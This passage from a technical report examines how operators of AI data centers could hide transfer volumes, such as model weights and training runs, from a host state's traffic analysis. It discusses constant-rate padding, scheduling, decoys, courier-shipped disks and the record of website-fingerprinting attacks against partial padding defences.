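On fiber that the company lights itself, sending the extra 240 Gb/s costs little. The company has already paid for the fiber and the transponders, which emit light whether or not they carry traffic. It does need gateways that can encrypt at full speed, and it can't lend the spare capacity to someone else. The costs are similar for a wavelength leased at a flat price.

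When capacity is billed by use, the dummy traffic adds to the bill. It comes to about 2.6 million gigabytes a day. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte, it would cost about $52,000 a day, or $19 million a year, compared with $35,000 a day for the data itself.

A company can reduce the waste by filling the gaps with non-urgent real traffic, such as backups. *ditto* (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) reports that private long-distance networks usually run at less than 60 per cent of capacity, but that Google's and Microsoft's run at close to 100 per cent because background copying makes up more than half of the traffic. Such a network would need dummy packets only when the backups ran out, but it has little room for growth.

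### When a burst exceeds the fixed rate

A company could save money by fixing the rate below the link's capacity, for example at 200 Gb/s. A 2-terabyte exchange between two training sites would then take at least 80 seconds instead of 40. If the servers sent it to the gateway at 400 Gb/s, a terabyte would have built up there after 40 seconds, far more than network equipment can normally hold. The gateway would drop packets, and the servers would detect the losses and slow down. None of this would be visible on the line, but the chips might sit idle waiting for data.

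A constant rate is much better suited to training methods that send a fragment of the model at every step, at a steady 8 Gb/s or so.

Meier and colleagues built a system called ditto that sends packets in a fixed pattern on a 100 Gb/s link, regardless of what traffic arrives. It runs on programmable switches, which cannot split packets, so the pattern is a short repeating sequence of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. An 800-byte packet waits for the next 1,000-byte slot and gets 200 bytes of padding. If no real packet is waiting for a slot, the switch sends a dummy packet.

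With recorded internet traffic, ditto lost almost nothing until the real load reached about 60 Gb/s. With packets of equal size, the limit was 90 Gb/s, which is probably the better guide for bulk transfers, since their packets are mostly full. Meier (2022) explains in *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* that above the limit, performance suffers but the protection holds. A well-known attack for recognising websites did no better than guessing on the padded link, even with only two sites to choose from. That test ran at 0.5 Gb/s because the team had to record the packets.

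The tempting alternative is to raise the rate when a burst arrives, which tells the observer about the burst. *TARANET* (2018), a design for an anonymity network, offers a compromise: the two ends of a link set the rate for each time of day in advance, from the traffic at that hour on earlier days. The rate is

B + k·Σ,

where B is the past average, Σ is the standard deviation and k is a safety margin. If the average for an hour is 160 Gb/s, the standard deviation 40 and k is 2, the link runs at 240 Gb/s, or one and a half times the average. A single burst does not change the schedule. A training run that lasts two months would, though, because it raises the averages from which the company calculates later rates.

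### What a constant stream still shows

The host state can still see that the link exists and can learn which two places it connects from the carrier's records or the gateways' addresses. It can also see the link's capacity, which sets an upper limit on the traffic, and any upgrades. If a company orders three more wavelengths between two data centers, the carrier can infer that the company expects much more traffic, but not what kind.

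When a link fails, routers send its traffic another way, which exposes the real volume if the backup route is not also set up for constant-rate sending. Any other line the company left out exposes its real volume too. Padding the link between two data centers also does not hide the volume of traffic between a chatbot's front-end servers and its users, or how much electricity the data centers use.

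Someone with access to servers at both ends can also probe the link from inside. Meier and colleagues describe an attacker who sends their own traffic through ditto and uses its delays and losses to estimate how much other traffic is using it. In a cloud data center, a customer might be able to do this. The test traffic would look unusual, so the operator might notice it.

### The record of partial padding

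Most research on padding that uses less bandwidth concerns web browsing, where an eavesdropper tries to identify the site a person is visiting over an encrypted connection. *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (Dyer, Coull and colleagues, 2012) tested nine schemes, including padding every packet to full size, and attacks still picked the right site out of 128 about 80 per cent of the time. An attack using only the total number of bytes in each direction was right 41 per cent of the time. Sending at a fixed rate required more than 400 per cent extra bandwidth to bring accuracy down to 5 per cent. Fixed-rate sending suits a data-center link better, since one constant stream can cover thousands of connections at once.

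Most later schemes have done no better. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) collects the strongest published attack on each of several defences for Tor, an anonymity network that already makes all its packets the same size.

| Defence | What it does | Sites identified by the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Adds dummy packets in quiet moments | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Adds random dummy packets, mostly near the start | 95.9% |
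| Surakav | Imitates realistic timing generated by a neural network | 81.5% |
| RegulaTor | Reshapes only the most revealing parts | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | Sends at a fixed rate | 25.3% |

Tamaraw is the only one of the five with a mathematical limit on how well any attack can do. The limit still allows some information to leak, because a longer page takes longer to send. A data-center link that never stops sending avoids this leak.

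An attacker needs little equipment to get past partial padding. In *Local Order Matters*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on an ordinary processor, using only the direction of each packet. It recognised 54.2 per cent of visits to 95 sites despite FRONT, compared with 94.1 per cent on undefended traffic. Accuracy dropped to 7.6 per cent when they shuffled the packets of each visit, so the network was relying heavily on packet order, which FRONT had disturbed but not hidden. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes the general weakness that a defence that disguises sizes may leave timing or direction to exploit, and vice versa.

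*Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (2026) reports that its newer system cuts attack accuracy by up to 95.89 per cent with about a forty-third of the bandwidth of earlier defences. But Khajavi and Wang note that later attacks have beaten almost every defence that lacked a proven limit. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) describes NetShaper, a middle course with a guarantee, which calculates the least extra bandwidth and delay needed for a chosen level of privacy.

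These tests overstate the attacker's success in some ways, since most assume that people load one page at a time from a known list. But an observer of a data-center link has the easier task of detecting whether, say, a terabyte crossed it overnight. Padding each packet barely hides that volume, because the packets in a bulk transfer are already full.

### Smoothing, schedules, decoys and disks

Sending model weights slowly hides the transfer well. A terabyte spread evenly over a day adds 0.09 Gb/s, which would be lost in the normal variation of a busy 400 Gb/s link, as long as link encryption hides which servers are sending. Sending at a constant rate hides a training run less well, because even a steady 8 Gb/s raises the link's average traffic for weeks.

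Sending files at the same hour every night hides the urgency of a transfer but not its size, unless the company also sends a terabyte of dummy data on nights when it has no files to send. A company might instead send occasional decoys. If it makes four real releases a year and 12 dummy transfers of the same size to the same data centers, only one transfer in four is real. The decoys have to match real transfers in every way the observer can check, including their timing relative to the company's announcements. They add only 12 terabytes a year for each destination. Decoy traffic for a training run would have to last as long as a real run, so the company may as well send at a constant rate.

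Shipping encrypted disks by courier keeps the transfer off the line. A petabyte that arrives within 24 hours has moved at an average of 93 Gb/s. This suits training data, checkpoints and weights, but is too slow for conversations and for gradients, which are needed within seconds or minutes. The host state can stop the courier at the border and copy or keep the disks, so the key has to travel separately.

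### What operators are known to use

The standards and at least one working prototype are public, but this doesn't show that anyone uses constant sending between AI data centers. Ditto, whose code is open, came out of a joint project between ETH Zürich and armasuisse, the Swiss defence ministry's procurement agency. According to Meier and colleagues, AT&T, Deutsche Telekom and Alibaba already use switches of the type it needs, though for other purposes. Seaman's *MAC Privacy protection* (2022) lists MACsec with "non-standard extensions" as existing practice among unnamed users who face well-resourced adversaries, which suggests that some of them had bought proprietary versions before the amendment existed.

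The large cloud companies' statements about their encryption allow only a partial inference about whether it hides traffic volume. Microsoft's MACsec leaves volume visible unless the company also uses privacy channels or encrypts the optical signal underneath. Amazon encrypts traffic between its regions at the physical layer. If that encryption covers idle time as well as data, a tap on those lines already records a constant stream, and Amazon's customers have this protection without asking for it.
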